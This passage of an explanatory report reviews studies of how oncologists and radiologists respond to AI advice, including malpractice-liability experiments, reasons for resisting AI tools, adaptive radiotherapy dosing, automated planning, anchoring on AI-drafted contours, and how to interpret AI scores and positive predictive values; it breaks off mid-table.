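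Both experiments concern images. The closest evidence on treatment comes from *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026). Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer who came to harm after chemotherapy. The hospital's usual AI system had recommended either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, and the doctor had accepted or rejected the advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. The researchers included German physicians because German courts rely heavily on medical experts, whereas American courts usually leave the decision to a lay jury.

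| Dose given | AI's advice | US adults | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard, accepted | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Nonstandard, rejected | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard | Nonstandard, accepted | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard | Standard, rejected | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The paper prints 60.07 for the German physicians' highest rating, but its other statistics show that this should be 6.07.)

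US adults rated each dose 0.42 points higher when the AI had recommended it than when the doctor had given it against the AI's advice. Among German physicians the difference was statistically clear only for the nonstandard dose, and among German adults only for the standard one. Doctors were most exposed to criticism when they went against both the AI and standard practice. When the AI recommended the nonstandard dose, participants judged accepting and rejecting its advice about equally reasonable. The US result replicates the finding of *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), which used the same case with 2,000 adults.

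None of these participants heard a trial with lawyers and competing witnesses, and the dosing study measured how reasonable they found each decision rather than what verdict they would reach. Every average rating was above the midpoint of the scale, so participants tended to find even the lowest-rated decision reasonable.

Still, the experiments show how fear of blame could produce both under-reliance and over-reliance in the same hospital. An oncologist who believes that the law punishes unusual treatment may refuse a good but unfamiliar recommendation. A radiologist, by contrast, has reason to go along with software that marks a spot she considers harmless. If she dismisses the mark and the spot proves to be cancer, the mark may be used as evidence against her. *Radiologist burnout*, a review from January 2026, notes that some institutions keep AI findings permanently on the stored images.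 If she accepts a false alarm, the patient bears the worry and the extra tests. Grayson Baird, a co-author of both radiology experiments, told Penn State that disagreeing with AI is too great a risk for radiologists.

A hospital can reduce both pressures by getting its insurer's position in writing and keeping the tool's local error rates on file. It can also have radiologists record their own readings before they see the AI's, although that takes time.

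### Advice the doctor can't explain

In the Dana-Farber survey, 84.8% of respondents said oncologists must be able to explain an AI decision model before anyone uses it in the clinic. Just 7.8% would accept a model that only researchers could explain. But Khumalo and Alaqra's interviewees did not see lack of explanation as a significant obstacle in image-based diagnosis.

The difference may lie in how easily a doctor can check the answer. A radiologist who sees a circle on a mammogram can examine the tissue inside it, whether or not she knows how the software works. An oncologist who reads "give drug B" has no similar way to check the recommendation. Before asking a vendor for better explanations, a department should find out whether doctors want to know how the model works or why a particular patient should have drug B. A trial result or guideline may answer the second question without any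 explanation of the model.

Hantel and colleagues also asked what respondents would do if an approved AI model recommended a different treatment from the one they had planned. The most common answer, given by 36.8%, was to present both options and let the patient decide. This answer was about as common among respondents who thought patients didn't need to be able to explain the model. Presenting both options avoids open disagreement with the AI, but it leaves the patient to choose between two recommendations with less information than went into either.

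In *Attitudes toward large language model-based Artificial Intelligence systems as an information source*, Moser, Buchecker and colleagues (2025) surveyed 400 radiotherapy patients in Munich and 200 staff in the field, about half of them physicians, between March 2024 and February 2025. Of the patients, 65.8% expected to keep trusting physicians more than LLMs even as the models improved, and only 28.7% were interested in using one themselves. The staff were much keener, as about 70% had already used an LLM and 75.5% could imagine using one to support patients' decisions. The survey covered LLMs as a source of information, not treatment advice, so it doesn't show how many staff would follow a recommendation. But it suggests that doctors who reject a particular tool need not be hostile to AI in general.

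### Having a say

In a survey by the physician network Sermo, reported in EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*, 99% of doctors said that physicians should have final authority over AI-assisted recommendations. Nobody is proposing to take that authority away from oncologists in the settings described so far, so complaints about autonomy are often about something else, such as who chose the software or what work feels like when using it.

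One group of radiologists in the interview study resisted a tool because nobody had told them about it early in the adoption process. Their resentment persisted even though other institutions had accepted the same tool. In the American Medical Association's survey, 55% of doctors wanted to be consulted about adopting AI and another 30% wanted responsibility for it. If a hospital leaves doctors out of the decision, they may resist even a good tool for years.

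Interviewees agreed less on when to involve clinicians. Most who discussed it wanted them involved in the design stage, but others preferred to wait until the software worked reasonably well. A hospital buying a finished product can't do much about its design, but it can let the doctors who will use the software test products on local cases and decide which to buy, if any.

Some interviewees worried that AI would reduce clinicians to passive bystanders and undermine their confidence. Letting doctors form their own view before the AI shows its answer may help, because they would still be doing the work they trained for. Consulting them before the AI is bought won't help much with this worry.

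### What colleagues will think

A doctor may also avoid AI because using it makes her look less able. *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which 276 clinicians at Johns Hopkins each read about a physician choosing a drug for a patient with diabetes. The physician used no AI in one version, used generative AI as her main tool for deciding in another, and used it only to check her own decision in the third.

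| Physician's use of AI | Clinical skill (1 to 7) | Overall competence (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.93 | 5.99 |
| To check her own decision | 4.99 | 4.94 |
| As the main tool | 3.79 | 3.71 |

Fellow clinicians rated the physician about a point lower when she used AI merely as a check, and more than two points lower when she relied on it. The same clinicians rated generative AI as slightly useful for making assessments accurate, at 4.30 out of 7, so they did not simply think it was worthless. Yang and colleagues point out that a doctor with a poor reputation can also lose referrals.

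The study didn't include a physician who looked the answer up in a textbook or called a colleague, so some of the penalty may apply to any visible help. The participants were volunteers from a single health system, and the study concerned diabetes rather than cancer. The experiment dates from August and September 2024. The share of US doctors with at least one AI tool in their practice has since risen from 48% to 72%, according to the American Medical Association, and the stigma may have faded as use became ordinary.

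In the same 2026 survey, 88% of doctors said independent validation was important to adopting a tool, but only 44% said the same of knowing other physicians who used it. People may underestimate how much their peers influence them, though. Some of Khumalo and Alaqra's interviewees thought informal talk among colleagues helped a tool gain acceptance. A respected consultant may persuade colleagues more than an email from management would if she tells the tumour board that she checked her plan against the software and what she thought of the result.

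### More work

Vendors promise that AI will save time, but clinicians have heard similar promises about electronic health records. Hospitals introduced those records partly to make documentation more efficient, yet Khumalo and Alaqra cite research in which renewing a prescription could take more than 20 steps. Doctors therefore have some reason to expect that AI will also add work.

Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, says in *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) that detection software can slow radiologists down because someone has to decide which detections are real. If software puts three marks on every scan and each takes 20 seconds to dismiss, a list of 60 scans takes an extra hour. Clinicians similarly have to check what LLMs write.

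Some of the extra work is temporary. One interviewee expected and accepted a slow, less productive first year while staff changed their routines. Others complained about having to revalidate the same tool in different cities of one region. A department should warn staff about the slow start, give them time for it, and measure how long the task takes before and after adopting the tool. If the tool still takes more time than it saves after the first year, and doesn't improve care enough to justify that, the doctors were right to resist it.

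### Fear of being replaced

About a decade ago Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon do their job better. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (2026), a commentary in Fortune, contrasts this forecast with a shortage of 600 imaging technologists in the San Francisco Bay Area. But technologists operate the scanners and don't interpret the images, so their shortage is weak evidence of demand for radiologists. Theo Zanos, head of health AI at Northwell Health in New York, says that radiologists are scarcer than ever. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, quotes him as predicting that doctors who use AI will replace those who don't.

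In the augmentation view, AI takes over parts of the job and the doctor remains necessary. Wu (2026) argues in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* that radiologists have little reason to continue with repetitive tasks that a machine does reliably, but that they can't delegate a task safely unless they understand it well enough to notice when the machine is wrong. Most of Khumalo and Alaqra's interviewees also expected AI to support clinical staff, and thought administrative jobs were at greater risk for now.

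However, the view that AI could replace doctors has become harder to dismiss. Tanner mentions a Harvard-led study in which o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024, matched or outperformed physicians in diagnosis and case management. Newer models are stronger. According to EMARKETER, some health experts now argue that AI alone could give better care than doctors, even those who use AI.

A health service could also need fewer doctors even if AI did not completely replace any of them. In the MASAI breast-screening trial, software allowed one radiologist, instead of two, to read most mammograms. While radiologists are scarce, a hospital can use the time saved to shorten its waiting lists. If the shortage ended, the hospital might create fewer posts. One interviewee thought job losses would take much longer than people had first feared, but added that "in the long run we may be working ourselves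 out".

Current shortages are therefore good evidence that a consultant's job is safe for the next few years, but weak evidence about a career that starts now and lasts until the 2060s. The trend in consultant vacancies and funded training posts in a trainee's specialty is more useful to her than a general forecast from either side, and her department should collect those figures before it tries to reassure her.

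Younger people seem more worried about AI. Moldt, Festl-Wietek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Perceptions, Professional Identity, and AI-Supported Clinical Decisions*, surveyed 93 medical students and 65 clinicians in Germany about whether AI threatened their sense of expertise, confidence and professional role. Students felt more threatened than clinicians, although both groups had largely similar expectations of AI. People who expected greater benefits from AI did not feel significantly less threatened. A presentation on how good the software is may therefore not reduce this fear, and could even make it worse.

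### Fear of losing skills

Worry about skill loss is widespread, but the figures depend heavily on the question asked. In Wolters Kluwer's *2026 Future Ready Healthcare Survey Report* (2026), 77% of US doctors and 70% of nurses were concerned about deskilling. The research firm Ipsos surveyed 355 clinicians in mid-March, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Wolters Kluwer Health survey examines AI use and concerns among clinicians, patients*. Wolters Kluwer sells reference tools to clinicians, so it has an interest in how they view AI from other sources.

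The 77% figure comes from the report's question about deskilling in general, although *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes it as physicians worried about "losing their skills". When the American Medical Association asked whose skills were at risk, 70% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned about medical students and residents, 40% about colleagues and 28% about themselves. Among doctors with less than ten years in practice, 35% were concerned about their own skills. In another survey, reported by Diagnostic Imaging, 39% of respondents were concerned about over-reliance and a resulting loss of skills.

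Most doctors worry about skill loss, but mainly in other people. They may be right that trainees are at greater risk, or they may be overconfident about themselves. None of these surveys tested anyone's skills, so they can't show which is true.

Not every lost skill matters, either. At the event Tanner covered, the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalled worrying that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Over 15 to 20 years, he said, the technology improved until surgeons could deal with many such complications without open surgery. But a hospital can't count on AI improving in the same way, and until it does, patients need doctors who can manage without it.

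Fear of replacement and fear of skill loss can sound alike. Asking doctors whether they would feel better or worse if the software were permanent and never failed helps to tell the two apart. A doctor who fears losing her skills should feel better, because she would never have to work without the software, while one who fears for her job should feel worse.

### Matching the response to the reason

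| Reason | Question that reveals it | Response that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Legal blame | Would you have accepted this advice if the insurer had agreed in writing to cover you? | Get the insurer's position in writing, keep local error rates on file, and record the doctor's own reading before the AI's |
| Advice she can't explain | What would you need to be able to tell the patient? | Supply the trial or guideline behind the recommendation, or limit the tool to outputs that doctors can check for themselves |
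| Loss of autonomy | When did you first hear about this tool, and what would you have changed? | Let users test products before purchase and reject them, and let doctors form a view before seeing the AI's |
| Colleagues' opinion | Would you tell the tumour board that you had used it? | Ask respected seniors to use it openly, as a check on their own decisions |
| Extra work | How long did the last ten outputs take you to check? | Time the task before and after, allow for a slow first year, and drop the tool if the benefit doesn't justify the work |
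| Fear of replacement | Would you feel better or worse if the software were permanent and never failed? (Worse) | Show the figures on vacancies and training posts, say what will happen to the time saved, and promise nothing the hospital can't guarantee |
| Fear of skill loss | The same question (Better) | Set aside regular cases to do without AI, and test unaided performance |

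## What radiation oncologists do with AI doses, plans and contours

Radiotherapy is a good field for studying how oncologists respond to actual AI recommendations, which their stated opinions of AI don't show. A dose is a number and a contour is a line with a measurable position, so changes to either can be measured. If an oncologist chooses a dose, sees the AI's recommendation and chooses again, the difference between the two doses shows how much she changed her decision.

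### Changing the dose partway through treatment

In standard radiotherapy, an oncologist sets the dose in advance and gives the same amount at every session. In response-adaptive radiotherapy, the oncologist checks partway through how the tumour and the healthy tissue have reacted, then raises or lowers the dose for the remaining sessions. A higher dose is more likely to control the tumour but also to injure the patient. Most hospitals don't yet use response-adaptive radiotherapy routinely.

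Niraula, Cuneo and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology*, tested what clinicians do with AI advice on this decision. Their software, ARCliDS, first estimates two probabilities for every possible dose: that the treatment will control the tumour, and that it will cause a serious complication. It bases them on 13 features of the patient and treatment, including blood proteins, scan measurements and the dose to the tumour. A second part of the software, which learned by trial and error to maximise a score, then recommends a dose. The basic score is:

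score = probability of tumour control × (1 − probability of complication)

A dose with an 80% chance of control and a 20% chance of a complication scores 0.64, which is the chance of control (0.8) multiplied by the chance of avoiding a complication (0.8). A higher dose that raised those chances to 90% and 40% would score 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, so the lower dose is better on this measure. The developers added bonus points for reaching clinical targets, such as a chance of control above 70% with a chance of complications below 17.2% in lung cancer.

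The probabilities were only moderately accurate, so clinicians had good reason to check the recommendations. Given one patient whose lung tumour stayed under control and one whose tumour did not, the software would rank the pair correctly about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure for liver complications was 68%.

Thirteen physicians and residents from two US institutions completed the study. Nine assessed the same eight lung cancer patients and eight assessed the same nine liver cancer patients, with four clinicians doing both. This produced 72 pairs of decisions for each disease. The patients had all finished treatment, so the clinicians' choices could not affect them.

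For each patient, the clinician looked at the scans, the treatment plan and the medical details, entered a dose for the remaining sessions and rated her confidence in it. She could not change that answer later. The next page showed the AI's recommended dose, its margin of uncertainty and a graph of the predicted outcomes at every dose. She then entered a dose and a confidence rating again, and answered four questions that produced a trust score from 0 to 5.

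| | Lung cancer | Liver cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Standard treatment | 30 sessions of 2 Gy | 5 sessions of 10 Gy |
| Doses the clinicians could choose | 1.5 to 4 Gy | 1 to 15 Gy |
| Decisions changed after the advice | 41 of 72 (57%) | 34 of 72 (47%) |
| Share changed by each clinician | 0% to 100% | 22% to 67% |
| Most common direction of change | Higher dose (31 of 41) | Lower dose (25 of 34) |

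(Gy stands for gray, the unit of radiation dose.)

Clinicians changed their dose more when the AI's dose was further from their own, and they seldom moved away from the AI's dose. The rank correlation between the size of the gap and the size of the change was 0.53 for lung and 0.60 for liver, where 1 means a bigger gap always went with a bigger change. Yet for most clinicians and most patients, the doses before and after the advice did not differ significantly as a group. Those comparisons could have missed real changes, because each included only eight or nine decisions and increases can cancel out decreases.

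Niraula and colleagues attribute the contrast between lung and liver to the diseases and their treatments. A liver session delivers five times the dose of a lung session, so clinicians worry more about injury. The training data suggest a more worrying explanation. Treatment had controlled the tumour in 95 of the 99 liver patients, so the software had only four failures to learn from and predicted good control at almost any dose. Its graph made it look as if lowering the dose would barely reduce tumour control. That may be true for some patients, but four failures are very little evidence about which doses are too low.

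The clinicians may have felt some of this unease. They tended to be more confident in doses close to the standard one, most clearly for liver cancer. When they raised a lung dose or lowered a liver dose, the most common changes, their confidence tended to rise less or to fall, although these correlations were weak.

### Who ignored the advice, weighed it or followed it

According to Niraula and colleagues, some clinicians disregard an AI system altogether, while others judge its recommendations case by case. The second group move towards the AI's dose if they think it will benefit the patient. Otherwise, they keep their own dose or use the predicted outcomes to find a third one.

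Two of the nine clinicians who assessed lung cases, numbers 7 and 8, kept their original doses, and the researchers class both as not believing in the system. Their answers don't quite fit that description. Clinician 7 objected that several trials had found no benefit from raising lung doses, which is a criticism of the treatment strategy as much as of the software. The lung cases alone might have made this clinician seem hostile to AI, but for a liver patient the clinician cut the dose from 7 Gy to 4 Gy after the AI recommended 4.2 Gy.

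Clinician 8 gave the AI the full trust score of 5 for every patient, which required agreeing with its recommended dose range. The clinician may already have been choosing similar doses, or may have clicked through the questions without much thought.

Clinicians agreed with each other slightly more when they had the AI's advice. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the score for individual clinicians rose from 0.10 to 0.20 for lung and from 0.12 to 0.20 for liver. These scores are still low, and the ranges of uncertainty overlap widely. As with Watson, we can't tell from agreement whether anyone was right.

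Nobody knows which doses were best, because each patient received only one course of treatment. The researchers therefore scored the changed decisions with the AI's own probabilities. The average gain was 0.001 for lung and 0.006 for liver, on a scale from 0 to 1, and those gains are real only if the AI's estimates were right. The researchers also report no evidence of over-reliance, but they could not have measured it because they had no recommendations they knew to be wrong. The patients were also in the software's training data, which probably made its predictions look better than they would for new patients.

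### Weight of advice

A common way to measure how far advice moves someone is the weight of advice. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, give the formula:

weight of advice = (final choice − first choice) ÷ (AI advice − first choice)

Suppose an oncologist first chooses 2.0 Gy per session, the AI recommends 2.4 Gy and she settles on 2.1 Gy. She has moved 0.1 Gy towards the AI's dose, out of a gap of 0.4 Gy, so the weight on the AI's advice is 0.1 ÷ 0.4 = 0.25. Her final dose is 75% of her first choice plus 25% of the AI's recommended dose.

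A weight of 0 means that the clinician ignored the advice, and 1 means that she adopted it completely. A negative weight means that she moved away from it, and a weight above 1 means that she went past it. Clinician 7's liver decision had a weight of (4 − 7) ÷ (4.2 − 7) = 1.07. This clinician commented that tumour control looked nearly identical at every dose, so it might be possible to omit the last two sessions. The graph may have been more persuasive than the recommended dose, and the weight alone can't distinguish between their effects.

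Rosbach and colleagues cite research finding that people typically move about 30% of the way towards advice, and a study in which general practitioners using AI to assess cancer risk moved about 54% of the way on average. Neither figure is a target for how far clinicians should move. Moving halfway is sensible if the adviser works independently and is about as accurate as the person taking the advice, but a department can't assume that its software meets those conditions.

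The weight measures how much the AI influenced the oncologist, but not whether that influence was good for the patient. A low weight is a fault only if the AI's advice was better than her initial choice. In the example, a weight of 0.25 means she under-relied on the AI if the best dose was 2.4 Gy, because she should have moved all the way. If the best dose was 2.0 Gy, even her small move was a mistake.

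The formula also fails when the first choice equals the advice, because it requires dividing by zero. When the two are very close, a small change can produce an extreme weight. An oncologist who goes from 2.0 to 2.2 Gy after the AI recommends 2.05 gets a weight of 4. Researchers often trim such values to between 0 and 1, which hides the cases where people overshot the advice or moved away from it.

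The average weight can also hide differences between doctors. If half of a department's doctors ignore the AI and the other half copy it, the average is 0.5, the same as in a department where every doctor settles halfway between their own answer and the AI's. The two departments have different problems, so it is better to look at each doctor's results separately, along with the gap between the two answers in each case.

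### When a real patient will get the plan

Clinicians may act differently when their choice will affect a patient. In 2021, McIntosh and colleagues tested this at the Princess Margaret Cancer Centre in Toronto with radiation plans for prostate cancer, which specify how the machine will deliver the radiation and how much each part of the body will get. *AI outperforms humans in creating cancer treatments but do doctors trust it* (2021), an account by UHN, the hospital network that includes the centre, describes the method. For each new patient, a machine-learning system found the most similar patients among 99 treated earlier and derived a plan from theirs. A radiation therapist made another plan in the usual way.

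The patient's oncologist then compared the two plans without knowing which was which. One group of patients had already been treated, so the choice did not affect their care. The second group was about to start treatment and would receive the plan the oncologist chose. The figures for each group come from AuntMinnie's *Will physicians trust radiation therapy planned by AI?*, a trade press report.

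| | Patients already treated | Patients about to be treated | All 100 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI plan acceptable | 92% | 86% | 89% |
| AI plan chosen over the human one | 83% | 61% | 72% |

When the treatment was real, acceptability of the machine-learning plans fell by 6 percentage points and preference for them fell by 22. McIntosh and colleagues concluded that the main cause was a change in how physicians perceived these plans. This is a little puzzling because the oncologists did not know which plans those were. They may have recognised the style of the machine's plans, or they may have chosen the kind of plan they were used to once a patient's health depended on the choice. The two groups also contained different patients, which could account for some of the difference.

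Oncologists still chose the AI plan for most of the patients about to be treated. They may have chosen it less often than for past cases because they under-relied on good plans, or because they looked harder and found real faults. Either way, a hospital that tests a planning tool on past cases should expect its doctors to use it less than the test suggests.

By the time the study came out, Princess Margaret was using machine-learning plans for most of its prostate cancer patients. Building the software had taken about six months, and getting everyone comfortable with it had taken more than two years. Two of the lead researchers receive royalties from a company for related technology.

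Later evidence on the drop is mixed. In a *Parallel/Opposed* article (Cardenas, Harms and Wang, 2026), two medical physicists debate how much humans should intervene in automated planning. Harms, who wants planners closely involved, cites several prospective studies in which physicians' preference for AI plans fell by a few percentage points between testing and clinical use. Cardenas, who wants to minimize routine intervention, cites a head and neck cancer study in which clinicians compared plans blind and chose the automated one for 29 of 30 patients. He acknowledges that much of the evidence for his position comes from older software based on templates and rules.

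*Clinical implementation of an automated VMAT treatment planning script* (Kovalchuk, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger record of routine use, from Stanford University. In an initial blinded test on 10 head and neck cancer patients, five physicians rated the automated plans acceptable in 94% of their judgments and the manual plans in 86%. Most of the physicians preferred the automated plan for seven of the 10 patients. The researchers then compared 500 manual plans from before the software's introduction in April 2020 with 500 automated plans from afterwards. The automated plans gave the tumour area similar coverage, and their highest dose to the brainstem was 3.6 Gy lower on average.

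The Stanford comparison was not randomised, and other improvements over those six years may have contributed. It also measured radiation doses rather than side effects. But it suggests that a physician at Stanford who rejected the automated plans on principle would often have chosen a worse plan.

In these studies, oncologists can rate a plan acceptable without preferring it. In *Evaluation of deep learning‐based automated radiotherapy planning for early‐stage lung cancer*, two oncologists rated every automated plan acceptable. But for tumours in the outer part of the lung, one preferred the automated plan in 62.5% of cases and the other in 37.5%. A department that wants to predict how its doctors will respond should ask more than one of them which plan they would use.

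Planners often edit AI plans that already meet every dose goal. In a breast cancer study that Harms and Cardenas both cite in their debate, 74% of AI plans met all the goals unedited, and small adjustments raised that to 86%. But dosimetrists, the staff who design the plans, also adjusted 35% of the plans that had met every goal unedited. Harms sees these edits as judgment that numerical goals can't capture, whereas Cardenas sees them as needless variation.

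Whether Cardenas or Harms is right depends on whether the edits help patients. *Quality assurance for deep learning-based proton therapy planning in routine clinical use* provides some evidence from throat cancer. Manual changes to AI plans increased the share of patients whose plan met all clinical goals. The estimated risk of complications also fell, but by so little that the researchers thought the drop unlikely to matter clinically. This favours Cardenas for routine cases. It is less relevant to a patient with, say, existing lung disease, for whom Harms would want the planner to protect the lungs more than usual.

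### Correcting a drafted contour

In the dose study, clinicians made their own choice before they saw the AI's. In contouring, the oncologist usually starts from the software's outline and corrects it. Researchers can't calculate weight of advice without a record of the oncologist's own first choice. But if they know where the outline should be, they can measure how much of the software's error remains after the corrections.

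*Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy* (Guberina, Khouya and colleagues, 2026) studied this question in bladder cancer treatment at University Hospital Essen in Germany. The bladder changes shape as it fills, so the hospital takes a new scan at each session and adapts the plan to it. Software transfers the target outline from an earlier scan to the new one, and a physician corrects the result.

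The researchers compared two algorithms that reshape the old outline to fit the new scan, both guided by AI-drawn outlines of the bladder and rectum. From 213 treatment sessions, they selected 13 short sections of outline where the algorithms differed by more than 5 mm. They chose sections near fixed landmarks, such as the pubic bone, so that they could work out the correct position.

Thirteen physicians then corrected both algorithms' outlines in separate sessions, without knowing which algorithm had drawn them. After correction, the worse algorithm's outline was further from the truth in 151 of 169 comparisons (89%). If the physicians had fully corrected the errors, the starting draft should not have mattered, and this would have happened only about half the time.

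The physicians noticed that some drafts were worse, and in 119 of the 169 comparisons they made larger corrections to the worse algorithm's outline, but these corrections were not large enough. On average, about 70% of the error remained, so a line that was 10 mm out in the draft would still be about 7 mm out after correction. The most effective physician left 43% of the error, and the least effective left it about as large as before. Physicians with more than two years of contouring experience left about 12 or 13 percentage points less of the error than those with less experience.

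When the researchers merged the physicians' 13 corrections into a consensus outline, about 62% of the error remained, which was not significantly better than the average physician's result. The mistakes did not cancel out, as they usually do when several people's judgments are pooled, because all the physicians had started from the same draft and stayed too close to it.

Errors that remain after physicians correct the outlines can leave part of the target with too little radiation. Planners treat a margin around the target to allow for movement and mistakes, and one purpose of adapting the plan at each session is to make that margin smaller. With a 3 mm margin, 23% of the tissue volumes that the corrected outlines missed would still have received less than 95% of the intended dose, compared with 8% with a 7 mm margin. Physicians who trust their corrections enough to shrink the margin could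 therefore lose some of its protection against these errors.

The missed volumes were small, typically 1.4% of the target, and the researchers had picked places where the algorithms disagreed. Elsewhere the two outlines were usually within about 2 mm of each other, though physicians removed only about a quarter of that difference too. The study covered only one hospital. Nobody drew the outlines from scratch, so it can't show whether a poor draft is worse than no draft. But the same physicians outlined the same anatomy differently depending on which draft they got, which is strong evidence that the draft affected the result.

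### Why a draft is hard to correct fully

Anchoring is the tendency to give too much weight to the first information one receives. Rosbach and colleagues measured it in 28 pathology experts who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images, first alone and two weeks later with AI. The AI's figure influenced their final estimates almost as much as their own earlier estimates did, and its influence grew under time pressure. Their estimates also became more accurate overall, so anchoring on the AI's answer isn't always bad.

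A drafted contour probably influences an oncologist more than a number does, because it is already on the scan. The edge of a target is often blurred, so several lines can look reasonable. Suppose an oncologist would accept any line within 3 mm of the one she would have drawn herself. If a draft starts 10 mm outside or inside her line and she moves it only until it looks reasonable, it will end up 3 mm off on the same side.

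That can't be the whole explanation, because in Essen the leftover error kept growing with the error in the draft. The physicians seem to have treated the draft partly as evidence of where the target was. Effort may also matter, since leaving a draft unchanged takes none. *Next-Generation Segmentation in Radiotherapy* (2026), a review of contouring software, notes that the drafts already look complete and plausible. It suggests a partial remedy, which is to direct the reviewer to the places where the model's uncertainty is highest.

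A reviewer also needs to know what to look for. In *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools*, Nealon, Douglas and colleagues tested whether staff would catch errors at the points where an automated process needed human input. The staff who uploaded and approved contours caught none of the errors at that step, and they had no training in checking contours.

Leaving a flawed draft alone can also be a deliberate choice. In *Clinical validation of AI‐assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning* (Arjmandi, Sebzari and colleagues, 2025), two experienced oncologists outlined the prostate by hand and later corrected AI drafts for the same patients. The researchers scored how closely each outline overlapped with an expert panel's, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical).

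| Prostate outlines compared | Drawn by hand | Corrected AI draft |
|---|---|---|
| The two oncologists with each other | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| First oncologist with the expert panel | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Second oncologist with the expert panel | 0.83 | 0.80 |

The uncorrected AI draft scored 0.74 against the panel's outline. The oncologists' corrections improved it, but both had done better drawing by hand. They agreed more with each other when they used the drafts because both had moved closer to the same imperfect outline. A department that judged the software by the reduction in disagreement would have counted this as a success. For the bladder and the tops of the thigh bones, which have clearer edges, the corrected drafts overlapped with the panel's outlines about as well as the hand-drawn ones did, or slightly better.

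Arjmandi and colleagues offer two explanations for the prostate results. The oncologists may have deferred to the AI without realising it, or they may have decided the draft was good enough and further editing wasn't worth the time. When the researchers made a new plan for each outline, all the plans met the hospital's dose criteria, which seems to support the second explanation. But a plan built around a misplaced outline can cover that outline fully and still miss part of the tumour. A department can check whether a draft was good enough by measuring the dose that the plan built on the corrected draft gives to a target outlined by someone who hadn't seen the draft.

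## What clinicians must know to interpret an AI output

An oncologist who corrects an AI-drafted contour can see the line she is approving, but other AI outputs are numbers, coloured patches or text, and a clinician who misreads them may act on them too readily or dismiss them too readily. If she takes a score of 40 out of 100 to mean a 40% chance of cancer, she may order tests for a woman who is very probably healthy. If she notices that nine flags in ten are false alarms and decides that the software doesn't work, she will start to ignore good advice. More than half of the US oncologists surveyed by Hantel and colleagues had no training in AI, so a department can't assume that its staff know how to avoid these mistakes.

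### Scores and thresholds

A score ranks cases by suspicion. The mammography software that Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) tested in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* gives each suspicious spot an abnormality score from 0 to 100, and the highest becomes the score for the whole examination. A mammogram that scores 80 is more suspicious than one that scores 40, but a radiologist can't tell from the scale how likely cancer is at either score. Two example mammograms in the paper both scored 40, one from a woman with cancer and one from a healthy woman. Some scores in the paper also have a percent sign, which makes them easy to mistake for probabilities.

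Scores from different products aren't comparable. In the MASAI trial, 10 was the highest score and meant that two radiologists would read the mammogram. The software that Al-Bazzaz and colleagues used marked spots that scored 10 or higher.

The threshold is the score that separates a positive result from a negative one. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues used 40 because, in an earlier study, the software at that setting cleared healthy women about as often as the average radiologist does in ordinary screening. The software displayed coloured marks from a score of 10 upwards, so a radiologist could see a mark on a mammogram classed as negative. Anyone who didn't know about the two cut-offs might take every mark for a positive result.

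### What a flag means

Suppose 10,000 women come for screening and 60 of them have cancer. The software has 80% sensitivity, so it flags 48 of the 60. It has 95% specificity, so it also flags 5% of the 9,940 women without cancer, which is 497.

| | Cancer | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 48 | 497 | 545 |
| Not flagged | 12 | 9,443 | 9,455 |
| Total | 60 | 9,940 | 10,000 |

The positive predictive value is the share of flags that are right, here 48 ÷ 545, or about 9%. It depends on prevalence, the share of the people tested who have the disease:

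positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Researchers often test software on sets of mammograms with a far higher proportion of cancers than a screening clinic would see, because they would otherwise need a huge number of mammograms. If 5,000 of the 10,000 women in a test set had cancer, software that flags 80% of women with cancer and 5% of healthy women would flag 4,000 of the women with cancer and 250 of the healthy women, so 94% of its flags would be right. More than one in six of the unflagged women would have cancer, compared with about one in 800 in a screening clinic.

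A radiologist who reads the 94% figure in a brochure and expects 94% of flags to be correct may treat a flag as close to a diagnosis, or may start ignoring flags after ten of the first eleven turn out to be false alarms. Both reactions are mistaken, because a flag raises a woman's chance of cancer from 0.6% to about 9%. That is far from a diagnosis, but it is nearly 15 times her initial risk and well worth a careful second look.

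Changing the threshold changes these numbers. If the department lowered the threshold until the software had 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, the software would catch six more cancers but flag 497 more healthy women. Only about 5% of the women it flagged would then have cancer.

Small differences in specificity matter a great deal when a disease is rare. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that radiologists with AI in MASAI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, with false alarms in 1.5%, or about 15 per 1,000. Roughly 30% of the women called back therefore had cancer. This is higher than the 9% in the example mostly because the false-alarm rate was 1.5% instead of 5%.

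Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' study shows how a threshold meant for one setting can mislead clinicians in another. Half of the study's 758 mammograms came from women with cancer. The software flagged 276 mammograms, and 261 of those flags (95%) were correct. With the same sensitivity and specificity, fewer than 10% of flags would be correct in ordinary screening, where cancer is much rarer.

Three radiologists read the set without AI and, six weeks later, with it. Pairs of them discussed the mammograms that either reader had flagged.

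| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
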